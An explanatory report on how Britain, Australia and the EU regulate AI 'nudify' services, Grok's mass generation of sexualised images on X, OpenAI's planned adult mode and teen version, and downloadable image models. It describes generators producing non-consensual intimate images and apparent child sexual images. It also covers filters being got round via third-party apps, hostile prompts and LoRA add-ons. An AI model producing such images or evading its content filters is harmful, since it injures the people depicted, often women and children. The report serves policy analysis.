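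Ofcom (2025) said it had already taken the block into account when setting the £50,000 fine, and the money went to the Treasury. BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* reported that Itai Tech had recently applied to strike itself off the register of British companies. Ofcom still collected the fine, but it can't assume that every company will pay. A lawyer for an American message board that Ofcom had fined £20,000 told the BBC that the company did not intend to pay.

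### Why the pornography rules apply

According to *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, by the law firm Katten, a chatbot falls outside the Online Safety Act if its users can't interact with each other, it doesn't search several websites, and it can't generate pornography. A typical nudify tool shows each picture only to the customer who asked for it and doesn't search websites, so it comes under the Act only because it can make pornography.

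In November 2024, Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) warned companies that sites with tools capable of generating pornographic material would need highly effective age checks. Ofcom treats whoever supplies the tool as the publisher of its pictures, so a nudify company is in much the same legal position as a film studio with its own pornography website, and has the same main duty to keep children out.

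A site where users share pictures with each other must assess the risk that users will come across illegal content, take steps to reduce that risk, and let users report illegal posts. A tool that delivers each picture privately has none of these duties under the Act. A nudify service with a public gallery therefore has more duties than one that sends a fake nude to a single customer, even though the woman in the photo cannot see the private picture to complain about it.

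Ofcom announced the fine as protection for children against online pornography and didn't mention the people in the photos. If Itai Tech had installed a good age check from the start, Ofcom would have had no case against it under these rules. The company shut out British adults as well as children, which protected the people in the photos more than the required age check would have, though the block is easy to get around with a VPN.

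### Australia's path from film ratings to generators

Australia's orders are based on its film ratings. Under the National Classification Scheme, R18+ and X18+ films are for adults only, and nobody may sell a film that is Refused Classification (RC). The Online Safety Act 2021 uses the same scheme to sort all kinds of online material, including AI-generated pictures, into class 1, which corresponds to RC, and class 2, which corresponds to the adults-only ratings.

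eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025), guidance from the country's online safety regulator, divides the two classes further. For sexual material, the main categories are:

| Film rating | Sexual content | Online class | Whom services must keep it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| R18+ | Realistically simulated sex, high-impact nudity | 2B | Children |
| X18+ | Real sex between consenting adults | 2A | Children |
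| RC | Certain fetish practices | 1C | Children |
| RC | Sexual exploitation of children | 1A | Everyone |

The third row is odd because nobody may sell a film with that content, even to adults, yet the online rules on age-restricted material only require services to keep it from children.

A picture's class depends on what it shows, so a fake nude of a real woman goes into the same class as a nude of an invented woman or a photograph of a paid model. The X18+ category is for sex between consenting adults, and eSafety includes AI-generated pictures in it. But the definition refers to consent as the picture shows it. A generated picture can show a real woman seeming to take part willingly in something that never happened, and an examiner who looked only at the picture would have no reason to refuse it.

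### Rating a service by what it can make

Australia regulates generators according to what they can produce. eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) defines a "high impact generative AI" service as one that uses machine learning to let people produce material and "is capable of being used to generate" high-impact material. The definition excludes services whose controls make the risk of generating such material "immaterial".

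This avoids the counting problem in the American one-third laws, because the share of sexual pictures doesn't matter. An office assistant with a weak filter can fall into the same category as a generator built for pornography, but a good enough filter takes it out of that category.

It is less clear how good the filter must be. Under eSafety's guidance, a risk is immaterial if its consequences are insignificant or it is very unlikely to occur. The regulator thinks the consequences of generating such material are almost always significant, so the risk is usually immaterial only if it is very unlikely. eSafety gives no figure for "very unlikely", and the likelihood depends on whether one considers a single request or the whole service.

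Suppose a service makes a million pictures a day and its filter lets through one forbidden picture for every 100,000 made. The risk per request is tiny, but the service makes about ten forbidden pictures a day. If the failures are independent, the chance of a day without any is about 1 in 22,000. The guidance requires a very low likelihood of high-impact material being made "on the service". Read literally, that test would cover almost every large generator. eSafety accepts that even general-purpose services that ban such material usually carry some risk, so it presumably doesn't apply the test that strictly.

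The standard on unlawful material and the code on age-restricted material also define high-impact material differently. The standard's definition starts at X18+, so it would not cover a generator that could make only R18+ nudes of adults. The code's definition includes those nudes. A tool that undresses anyone in any photo meets both definitions because it can also make illegal images of children.

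### The separate duties on unlawful and age-restricted material

The standard on unlawful material took effect on 22 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Online Safety Industry Standard 2024 under the Online Safety Act 2021*. A company that runs a high-impact generator must prevent it from producing child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, test its models regularly and fix the weaknesses it finds. These duties apply whatever the customer's age. The legal category of child sexual exploitation material includes depictions of anyone who "appears to be or is described as a child", so it covers images of children who don't exist.

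Industry associations wrote the code on age-restricted material. eSafety's *Background to the Age-Restricted Codes* reports that in April 2025 the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, told the associations their first drafts wouldn't protect the community well enough. She registered the revised code for generators and other websites that September, and it took effect in March 2026.

eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025) sorts high-impact generators into three tiers, according to how likely children are to use them to make restricted material. A service built mainly to generate pornography goes into the top tier automatically. It must check ages before it lets anyone in, or at least before it lets them generate pornography, and a separate measure requires a check before customers can view pornography already on the site. A middle-tier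 service can choose between age checks and a filter that prevents the restricted pictures, much as it could in Britain. The accepted methods include most of the British ones, and also a parent's confirmation.

eSafety can take a company straight to court for breaching the standard. For a breach of the code, it must first issue a direction to comply, and the company risks a penalty only by ignoring it. The maximum for an individual is 30,000 penalty units of A$330 each. A company can owe five times as much, or A$49.5 million.

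The standard protects children in uploaded photos and the code protects those who want to use the service, but neither requires a company to refuse a photo of an adult who hasn't consented.

The complaints rules have a similar gap. Both the code and the standard require high-impact generators to give their users a way to report unacceptable material, but don't require them to offer it to anyone else. That suits a viewer who comes across something shocking, but the woman in a fake nude is usually not a customer and may not know which service made it. An age check could make complaining even harder for a 15-year-old victim, who might have to pass it to reach the complaints form unless the company makes the form available without the check.

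### Warnings and directions

eSafety acted first under the standard. In September 2025 eSafety formally warned a British-based company whose two nudify websites had about 100,000 Australian visitors a month. Schoolchildren had used both to make fake sexual images of other pupils. The regulator found that the company had failed to put in proper safeguards against sexual images of children. Late that year the company withdrew from Australia, by which time eSafety was counting three services.

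The new code gave eSafety a simpler breach to prove, because a regulator can find a missing age check by opening the website. To show that a filter is inadequate, the regulator has to establish what the generator will produce.

Two months after the code took effect, eSafety (2026) issued its first direction under it, to an Argentina-based company that had ignored earlier contact. Its service was getting nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month. The company had 14 days to introduce protections for children, after which eSafety could seek penalties and order search engines to remove links to the service.

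A later direction, dated 16 June, shows how narrow these orders are. eSafety's *Notice Directing Compliance with Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2026) identifies two breaches by another service, which had let people generate pornography and view pornography without an age check. The direction gave the company a month to correct both breaches but did not require it to do anything for the people in the photos.

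In mid-2026, eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts* reported that a service with 50,000 visits a month had withdrawn from Australia after a 14-day direction, along with two associated services. Australians could still see the landing pages, but the content was blurred and they could not log in. The services indicated they would stay offline until they had age checks. Another company had promised to comply within three weeks.

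eSafety counted the seven most widely used nudify services in Australia and said that all of them had either withdrawn or taken steps to comply. The seven appear to be the three from 2025, which had since returned with age checks, the three that had just gone offline, and the one whose owner had made the promise. On that reading, the regulator had persuaded every major operator to respond, including companies abroad, but none of the seven had necessarily left for good.

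That is still a better record than one might expect against businesses of this kind, probably in part because blocking one country costs them little. A company with customers worldwide may prefer losing its Australian customers for a few months to risking a large penalty or removal from search results.

### The services that came back

The three services that withdrew in 2025 have a new owner. eSafety says they now have additional safety measures, including mandatory age checks, but its announcements don't describe the other measures or give any test results.

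The original warning concerned sexual images of children. An age check alone can't fix that breach, because the services must prevent such images even when the customer is an adult. To do so, the relaunched services would also need a filter that recognises children in uploaded photos.

Such a filter is harder to get right than an age check on users. Software can easily mistake a 17-year-old for an adult. A pornography site can ask a visitor whose age is in doubt to take a second check, but a nudify service can't ask the person in an uploaded photo. To be safe, it would have to refuse every photo of someone who looks under about 25. This would exclude many photos of adults, and a company that earns money from each picture has little reason to do it voluntarily.

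The relaunch offers less protection to an adult in the photo. The services are open again to the customers most likely to target her, and an age check doesn't require the company to ask whether she agreed. The new owner might have added such a rule, but eSafety hasn't reported one.

A woman depicted in a nudified image can get help after somebody shares it. Australia's eSafety runs a scheme for intimate images shared online without consent, including deepfakes, and says it removes up to 98% of the material. It can also order the person responsible to take further action. But she has to find out about the image first, and by then her colleagues or family may have seen it, which removal can't undo.

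Inman Grant has said that nudify services have "absolutely no positive use case" and badly harm adults, mostly women. She described the code as requiring them "at the very least" to keep children out. Her orders therefore set a minimum under her existing powers. The Australian government announced in September 2025 that it intended to ban these services altogether. Until a ban takes effect, a relaunched service can truthfully tell customers that it has the required age checks, which may make it look more respectable than it is.

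### Harm to the viewer and harm to the person in the picture

Age limits on films and pornography rest on the idea that the viewer is the person at risk. A 12-year-old who watches an X18+ film may be frightened or misled by it, and an age check prevents that. The limit achieves its purpose once only adults are watching. Other laws cover how studios treat performers.

The person most at risk from a nudify service is usually the person in the photo, not the customer. If a 15-year-old boy makes a fake nude of a classmate, he may be harmed by seeing it, but she is harmed far more. An age check that stops him happens to protect her too, but it would still let her 19-year-old neighbour upload the same photo.

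How much an age check helps the people depicted therefore depends on how many of these pictures children make. Neither regulator has published that figure. Ofcom did not give the ages of the site's users in its account of the Itai Tech case, and eSafety's figures for visits or visitors do not separate children from adults.

The evidence on victims is better. On the plainest reading of eSafety's figures, it received more than twice as many reports from under-18s about digitally altered intimate images in 18 months as in the previous seven years, over nine times the earlier monthly rate. Four in five of the reports involved the targeting of girls or women. Some of the rise could reflect greater awareness of the scheme, though eSafety believes most cases still go unreported.

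These reports show that many victims are children, but they don't show who made the pictures. eSafety relies on individual cases to learn that. It found that pupils had used the two websites covered by its 2025 warning to target their peers, and it says that a significant number of recent cases involving AI-generated sexual images of children were in schools. Cases that come to light in schools are likely to involve pupils as both makers and victims, so they are a poor guide to nudify customers in general.

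An example with invented numbers shows why the missing figure matters. If under-18s made 90% of the fake nudes of school pupils but only 5% of those of adults, an age check that stopped 80% of what under-18s would have made would prevent 72% of the fake nudes of pupils but only 4% of those of adults.

| | Pictures of pupils | Pictures of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Made without an age check | 1,000 | 1,000 |
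| Made by under-18s | 900 | 50 |
| Prevented by the check | 720 | 40 |
| Still made | 280 | 960 |

The same check would prevent 72% of the pictures of pupils and 4% of the pictures of adults. If half of the children it stopped went to another service, these figures would fall to 36% and 2%. Someone who cares mainly about schools could reasonably consider this a success, while a women's charity would see almost no change in the number of pictures of adults.

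### The argument from friction

Inman Grant argues that age checks help by slowing people down. She calls them "by no means a silver bullet" but a critical safeguard, and says regulators need to keep "adding friction" by restricting access to nudify services and making them harder to profit from. Her main example is schools, where she argues that barriers will disrupt the behaviour and make it harder for pupils to harm their peers.

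This argument is plausible, particularly for impulsive acts. A nudify app needs only one photo and a few seconds, and a boy who would use it on a dare may give up if he has to show a passport. The services that went offline in Australia are even harder to use, because a borrowed passport won't get anyone in.

Friction works less well when one user can affect many people. On a pornography site, a child who gets past the check watches the films alone, or perhaps with a few friends. In a school, one pupil with access to a nudify service can supply pictures to everybody. Suppose five pupils in a year group would use such a service, and an age check has an independent 80% chance of stopping each of them. The chance that it stops all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The check would probably reduce the number of pictures a good deal, but at least one pupil would still get in, and cause an incident, in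 about two-thirds of such year groups.

Some final-year pupils are also 18 already, and could pass the check honestly.

Closing one service also does not remove the demand for it. Australian traffic to the Argentina-based company's service rose sharply in the six months before eSafety's direction, a period that includes the months after the three earlier services withdrew. Some of those services' customers may have moved to it. If so, they were probably a minority, because it had nearly 40,000 monthly visits, while the two websites in the 2025 warning had about 100,000 monthly visitors, each of whom could make several visits. Others could have gone to smaller services, or to the apps that test accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old could still download in 2026.

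The count of seven services and the traffic figures can't show whether fewer pupils became victims. The best test would be to compare the number of incidents in schools before and after the services withdrew. eSafety already records reports from under-18s and could publish monthly totals, though a fall in reports might also mean that fewer victims were coming forward.

An age check may also deter some adults if it requires them to reveal their identity. A man who hands over his passport before making a fake nude of a colleague might worry that police could trace him. The most private checks remove much of that worry, because the service receives only confirmation from an outside supplier that he passed, and there may be no name for the police to find. This privacy protects ordinary visitors to pornography sites, but it also protects people making abusive pictures. To deter them, a regulator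 would have to ask the service to keep identity records that pornography sites are right not to keep.

eSafety is also looking beyond the services themselves. It is examining whether app stores and search engines meet their own duties under the codes when they lead Australians to nudify tools, and Inman Grant wants device manufacturers to help as well.

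## Grok and ChatGPT: adult settings in general-purpose assistants

A nudify service does one thing, so it can check ages on its front page without inconveniencing people who came for something else. Grok and ChatGPT are general assistants that millions of people use to write, search and draw, so an adults-only rule has to apply to the function that makes sexual pictures. xAI, Elon Musk's company, gave Grok a sexual setting with weak controls. OpenAI promised an adult mode for ChatGPT in October 2025 and still hasn't released it.

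### The sexualised pictures on X

In 2025 xAI gave Grok a setting for sexual content, which Quartz reports X called "spicy mode". The larger problem began on 29 December, when, according to The Independent, users of X, the social network that Musk also owns, got a feature for altering photos of real people, including by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis. Users sent their requests to Grok's account on X, which posted the results. Strangers could therefore see the pictures immediately, whereas a nudify service usually delivers a fake nude to one customer.

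The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, produced the most detailed count. It used AI to help sort a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made in 11 days, and classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. The New York Times (2026) made a deliberately cautious estimate that at least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The two figures are closer than they look because the Times estimate covered nine days and left out men and children.

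With a sample of 20,000, the sampling error on the 65% is less than one percentage point. The definition of "sexualised" affects the figure much more. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the CCDH also didn't look at the original photos or the users' requests, or establish whether anyone had consented. The 3 million therefore include an unknown number of images of invented people and of users' edits of their own photos. If only a tenth showed real people who hadn't consented, that would still be 300,000 images in 11 days.

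The estimate for children is less certain. The CCDH's figure of 23,338 is based on about 101 sampled images, each representing about 231 others, so sampling error alone could put the true figure between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That wording treats a middle estimate as a minimum and assumes that every image the CCDH called sexualised meets the legal definition, which some may not.

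According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sampled images of children were still on X on 15 January, and anyone with the direct link could still open pictures from deleted posts.

Very few people complained to regulators. In its first statement, eSafety said reports about Grok had gone from almost none to "several" over a couple of weeks. A regulator that waited for complaints would have badly underestimated the problem, even though these pictures were public and the people in them were more likely to find out about them than victims of a nudify service.

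### What xAI restricted

xAI and X announced three kinds of restriction in January 2026.

| Date | Restriction | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers may use the image feature | Payment |
| 14 January | Grok's account on X may not edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing | Content of the picture |
| Mid-January | No revealing or sexualised images in places where making them is illegal | Location and content |

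None of them checked a user's age.

It isn't clear how much the payment rule covered. The law firm RPC, in *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, describes it as a limit on image tools used through Grok's account on X. Rintoul, in *Australia’s internet regulator launches second probe into X*, reports that xAI was moving all its image generation behind a paywall. If RPC's narrower description is right, someone without a subscription could still have made images in Grok's own app.

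Nobody has published a count that isolates the effect of the paywall, because the CCDH's 11-day study period ended at about the time the paywall began. The paywall probably cut the number of images a great deal, since most people won't pay to try a new feature. But Grok had been making about 273,000 sexualised images a day, so even a 95% cut would have left nearly 14,000 a day, made by people who cared enough to pay.

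Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026) reports that Musk would stop Grok from making such images in jurisdictions where creating them was illegal. This location rule doesn't protect a woman in a country with a strict law if the user lives somewhere without one, and her friends can still see the image on X.

The rule is awkward even within one country, such as Britain. In mid-January it was already a crime there to share an intimate image of an adult without consent, including an AI-generated one. Creating one, or asking someone else to, became unlawful only on 6 February (Ofcom, 2026). On X the distinction hardly mattered, because Grok made the picture and posted it in one step. But a rule that followed the law on creation would have left images made in private chats with Grok uncovered for about three weeks.

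The limit on editing is the only one of the three that protects the depicted person from every user, regardless of location or payment. The evidence on how well it worked is mixed. In the Tech Transparency Project's app-store tests, Grok's own app refused to undress women in uploaded photos, but another company's app that used Grok produced a topless picture. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform. Because finding a picture there doesn't show when Grok made it, the filter may have failed or the platform may not have removed pictures made before the limit, and these faults need different remedies.

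### Why a paywall is not an age check

A credit card can show that its holder is an adult, but a child can also get past a paywall with a debit card or through a family subscription that a parent pays for. To use a paywall as an age check, the company would have to accept only credit cards, refusing even gift cards and app store credit, and have some reason to think that the cardholder was the person using the account.

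A paywall has some advantages over an age check. Users pay for each account, so they lose money if one is closed for abuse. Payment also leaves a billing record, which police could use to trace a fake nude to the person who requested it. The most private age checks leave no such record. Someone who cared only about deterring abuse by adults might reasonably prefer the paywall.

But charging for the feature also means that the company earns money from the people who want it most. If xAI had relied on payment alone, it would have been selling subscribers the ability to digitally undress strangers, and the women in the photos would have benefited only in that it happened less often.

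### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Katten separates the allegations into two main groups. The first concerns illegal content and covers whether X assessed the risks before it introduced or changed Grok, took proportionate steps to keep intimate image abuse and sexual images of children off the platform, and removed them quickly. The second concerns children as viewers and includes whether X had adequate age checks for pornography.

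The investigators demanded documents and also ran tests. In February, Ofcom announced that its researchers would examine X and Grok over two months using accounts and devices under its control, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, reports that accounts without a completed age check could open age-restricted pornography in certain circumstances. X fixed the flaw immediately when Ofcom raised it. The flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation. Ofcom then narrowed the investigation to illegal content. It made no findings on X's child-protection duties but may return to them.

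Ofcom still listed the case as open in early December. It had not announced a provisional decision, which it must do before imposing a fine, but it had promised another update by the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

It makes sense that the age-check problem was solved first. An investigator can log in with an unverified account and see whether pornography appears, and an engineer can change the setting that let it through. But to decide whether X did enough about illegal pictures, Ofcom has to establish what the company knew before each change to Grok and what it could reasonably have done. The illegal pictures were the reason for the investigation, yet nearly eleven months after it opened, Ofcom had not ruled on them.

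Ofcom can also regulate Grok more easily on X than as a standalone service. The standalone service answers each user privately, so British rules on illegal content mostly don't apply to it, and in February Ofcom said it was "currently unable" to investigate illegal images made there. Ofcom could only consider whether the service's ability to make pornography meant it needed age checks, and it had not opened an investigation into xAI at that point.

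Ofcom's powers over a picture made by Grok therefore depend on where a British user requests it. If the user asks Grok's account on X, Ofcom can examine whether X protected a woman shown in the picture. If the user asks the standalone service, Ofcom can examine only whether the picture is pornographic and the user an adult. A private picture of a woman in a bikini would probably not count as pornography, so it might fall outside the Online Safety Act altogether. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, may be able to fill some of this gap. In an investigation opened on 3 February, it is examining whether X and xAI used people's personal data lawfully and had safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

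Three days after opening its investigation into X, Ofcom announced one into Novi Ltd, a smaller company that runs the generative AI service Joi.com. According to Katten, the Novi case concerns only whether the company assessed how likely children were to use the service and whether it kept them away from pornography. Ofcom opened the case under its programme on age checks for adult sites, where the usual rules fit well enough.

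### The European and Australian investigations

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, the biggest platforms must identify and reduce the serious risks their services create. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 26 January, announces an investigation into whether X did this before it added Grok's functions in Europe, and whether it first sent the Commission the special risk report that the law requires before such a large change. The announcement mentions illegal images, violence against women and harm to people's wellbeing, but not age checks.

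Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three published annual risk reports. She argues that the legal and technical ties between X and Grok's developer make Grok either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case. She also notes that Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, though the product had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

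Her most telling point is about how X understood child protection. The reports dealt mostly with age assurance and minors' access to the platform. They rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" and described the controls as adequate. A company that thinks of children mainly as users to keep out may overlook the children in the pictures, who need not have an account.

The Commission had not decided the case when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. She fears that pressure from the American government will weaken enforcement, and asks whether Europe needs more rules when it hasn't yet enforced its existing ones. An EU ban on nudification tools took effect that week. In the United States, xAI is suing Minnesota over a similar state law.

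eSafety opened two investigations in January. Rintoul quotes Julie Inman Grant, the commissioner, who described one as an inquiry into X for hosting sexual abuse material involving children. The other asks whether Grok broke the Australian standard that requires high-impact generators to prevent such material. Neither was about the age of Grok's users. The code that requires age checks on generators took effect only on 9 March, two months after the wave of pictures.

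eSafety has published no outcome for either. eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* has entries up to 6 November 2026, and none names X or Grok. The regulator withheld some companies' names, but its unnamed entries from 2026 all concern the codes on age-restricted material, so they are unlikely to be these cases in disguise.

| Regulator | Allegations about age checks | Allegations about illegal images | Position in early December 2026 |
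|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Children could reach pornography on X; set aside without findings | X failed to assess, prevent and remove them | Open |
| European Commission | None in the announcement | X failed to assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok | Undecided |
| eSafety | None | X hosted them and Grok made them | No published outcome |

Without waiting for an investigation, Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. A block stops harmless uses along with harmful ones, which matters more for a general assistant than for a nudify site. It also can't stop a user in another country from editing an Indonesian woman's photo.

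### OpenAI's plan for ChatGPT

OpenAI intended to check users' ages before allowing erotica, since Altman had promised it only to "verified adults". After repeated delays, ChatGPT still has no adult mode, so its ordinary restrictions apply to anyone who asks for erotic content, A Crítica reports.

It was never clear whether the adult mode would include pictures. "Erotica" usually means writing, and A Crítica describes the plan as more mature conversations, some of them erotic. In Britain, explicit pictures would bring the adult mode under an age-check duty that exempts written erotica.

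The two main objections to the plan are that OpenAI may be unable to keep children out and that users may grow attached to the chatbot. Only the first concerns the age check, since even a perfect check would not help a lonely 40-year-old who becomes attached.

While the adult mode was still pending, OpenAI began introducing a stricter version for minors. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that the rollout of ChatGPT for Teens, which excludes romantic language, began on 18 August 2026 for every user under 18 whom OpenAI can detect. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*, says more cautiously that OpenAI will attempt to enrol young users automatically.

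Common Sense Media, an American organisation best known for rating films and apps for parents, tested the teen version that autumn and called it an unacceptable risk. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that guardrails OpenAI had described weren't working as promised, and *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports failures in five key areas. Guessing a 14-year-old's age correctly does little to help her if the restrictions in the teen version don't work.

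OpenAI also has controls that apply regardless of the user's age. In November, it released a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, along with guidance for other developers. An adult mode would need tools like this as much as a children's mode does.

### Testing age inference

OpenAI estimates age from how people use ChatGPT. Ofcom calls this method age inference and has "serious doubts" about some versions of it. In its July study of age checks, Ofcom found that these systems performed unevenly and that some may have missed many children. It told companies to replace age inference or add one of the methods it accepts, unless they had reliable evidence that their system was highly effective.

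Ofcom based this on social networks, so it doesn't prove that ChatGPT's system is bad. ChatGPT may have better information, because people tell it about their homework, their jobs and their children, but a new account has no history. The method also works worst on the minors it most needs to identify, since a 17-year-old who wants the adult mode has a reason to write like an adult.

Adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for minors can appeal with a selfie or a document. This looks like the additional method that Ofcom wants, but its effect depends on who has to use it. A hypothetical service has a million users, 100,000 of them under 18, all of whom want the adult mode. Its software misjudges the age group of 10% of the minors and 10% of the adults. A separate check of documents or faces stops 95% of minors and passes every adult.

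| Rule for entering the adult mode | Minors admitted | Adults who must prove their age | Adults shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference alone | 10,000 | 0 | 90,000 |
| Inference, with proof as an appeal | 14,500 | 90,000 | 0 |
| Proof from everyone | 5,000 | 900,000 | 0 |
| Both inference and proof | 500 | 810,000 | 90,000 |

The appeal makes access easier for adults but lets in more minors than inference alone. The 10,000 minors the software mistook for adults never face the second check, and the other 90,000 can try again through the appeal. A challenge age instead sends doubtful cases to the second check before anyone gets in.

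The 10% figure is invented, though Axios has reported a higher overall error rate for ChatGPT's age estimates. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing how often its software mistakes minors for adults, with separate rates for each age and for new accounts.

If "verified adults" means what it appears to mean, OpenAI would have to use the third or fourth rule. Age inference would then be useful mainly for choosing the right version of ordinary ChatGPT. Every adult who wanted the mode would have to show their face or a document to OpenAI, which may also hold years of their private conversations, or to one of its suppliers. Many customers who want only one racy picture would probably not bother.

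### A gate inside a larger product

An age check on the whole assistant would shut out teenagers who use it for schoolwork, so the company must rely on a filter to keep sexual pictures out of the ordinary mode, and even a very good filter sometimes fails. In OpenAI's tests of its latest image generator, hostile prompts on sexual themes produced a forbidden picture about 0.5% of the time. A teenager who made 100 such attempts would have about a 39% chance of at least one success, if each attempt were independent and nobody closed the account first. Improving the adult mode's age check would not change that figure, because the teenager never asks to enter that mode.

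Plenty of parents would let a child use their ChatGPT account for homework, though few would let a child use a pornography site, so general-purpose assistants have a problem that pornography sites rarely do. If the parent has passed an age check and left the adult setting on, the software would treat the child as a verified adult. A sensible design would switch the setting off after each session and require a PIN or face scan to turn it on again. Streaming services already let parents lock an adult profile in much the same way, and unlocking it takes a few seconds.

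The company also has to apply its limits everywhere people can use the same generator. Vergnolle counts three variants of Grok, and outside developers can build apps on the model. A rule for Grok's account on X doesn't automatically apply in the standalone app, and a rule in xAI's own app may not apply in an outside developer's. xAI could have stopped the other company's app from making its topless picture by building the limit on real people's photos into the model's service, so that it applied to every app. An age check is harder to apply to every app because the outside developer deals with the customers and xAI may never learn who they are.

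## Downloadable models and the missing point of sale

xAI can still tighten the rules for every outside app built on Grok, because those apps send their requests to xAI's computers. The maker of a downloadable model gives up that control when it releases the files. Someone can copy them once and make pictures for years without contacting the maker again. A pornography site can check a visitor's age when he comes back, and a sex shop can check it at each sale, but a model on a home computer involves no later visit or sale.

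Model-hosting sites, payment companies, app stores, search engines and operating system makers still have some influence over how people find, pay for or run these models. None of them normally sees the pictures a user makes at home.

### From Stable Diffusion to the current models

Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in 2022, became the best-known family of downloadable image generators. The first version came with a separate checker that looked for sexual content in finished pictures. A company decides whether to run such a checker on its own computers, but home users decide for themselves, which is why *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes filters on open models as often ineffective.

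With the second version, Stability AI tried to limit what the model learned by leaving out training images that software had scored as very likely to be sexual. This limit is part of the model itself, so every copy has it. But *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) cites later work in which these models still produced explicit pictures.

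Users can also train a downloadable model further. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of someone who trains a model on photographs of cows to get better pictures of livestock. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on to use with it. This takes little enough computing power to do on a home computer, and people can share the add-on as a separate file. If a company releases a fairly limited model, a stranger may therefore add the missing ability a month later. Creţu and colleagues found that removing images of children from training data gives limited protection for models that stay on a company's computers and none for downloadable ones.

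Newer models have made the add-ons more popular. Black Forest Labs released a downloadable generator called Flux in August 2024, and by early 2025 the hosting site Hugging Face had more than 3,000 variants of it. The current generation also includes Krea 2, Z-Image and Qwen Image. Sogni, a service that runs more than 160 open models for its customers, lists all of these on its marketing page *The creator-first Civitai alternative* (2026). It advertises over 50 of its models as "uncensored" and limits those to customers aged 18 or older who opt in. A hosted generator like Sogni could check ages at every login, but customers who run the same model on their own computers don't have to log in.

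A model's maker can also change the licence. From 31 July 2025, Stability AI's terms banned the use of its models for sexually explicit pictures. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the company was withdrawing Stability AI's core models from its hosted generator on 30 July. Civitai complied because it is a business with a known address and something to lose. Someone who had downloaded Stable Diffusion in 2023 may never have heard about the new terms, and Stability AI had no practical way to find out what they were making.

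### An age check at download

A hosting site could still ask for proof of age before providing a file, as a sex shop does before selling an R18 disc. The comparison seems to favour the age check at first, because discs also change hands after the sale. Under the Video Recordings Act, an adult who buys an R18 disc may lend it to a friend for free but, like any other seller, may sell it only in a licensed sex shop.

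But an owner who lends a disc has to do without it, and he usually knows the borrower. Someone who posts a model online keeps his copy and lets anyone who finds the page download another. Copying a commercial disc also breaches copyright, while many open licences expressly allow people to share the model.

Suppose 5,000 adults pass an age check and download a model, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of posting a copy on a page with no check. On average, five would post one, and the chance that nobody does is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Anyone could download a posted copy without an age check, whereas if five owners of a film disc each lent it to one person, only five more people would see the film.

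An age check on the official download page would still stop some children. A 13-year-old who follows a link there may give up, particularly if running the model also takes a powerful computer and patience. The check would work best in the first days after release, before copies spread. It would be least effective against teenagers who know where enthusiasts share files, and it would not protect people depicted in images that adults make.

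British law may not require such a check. Under Part 5 of the Online Safety Act, a picture counts as published when a tool on the service generates it, and a page that only supplies files does not generate pictures. Civitai had wider duties because its users also post pictures there. It chose to block Britain from 24 July 2025, the day before the rules on pornography took effect. Civitai blamed biometric age checks, legal risk assessments and personal liability for staff in a notice reproduced in the Privacy Guides forum thread *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*. The company said it could not feasibly manage all this "with a team of our size".

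The age checks cost a few pence each and were probably the smaller part of that burden. The block made Civitai harder for British children and adults to reach, but models already on British computers kept working.

### Model-hosting sites

Hosting sites have the most direct control because they can refuse a file before anybody downloads it. Hawkins and colleagues identified almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making pictures of identifiable people, nearly all of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them about 15 million times since November 2022. Of 2,000 that the researchers examined closely, 96% depicted women. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Making a variant could take as few as 20 pictures of the person.

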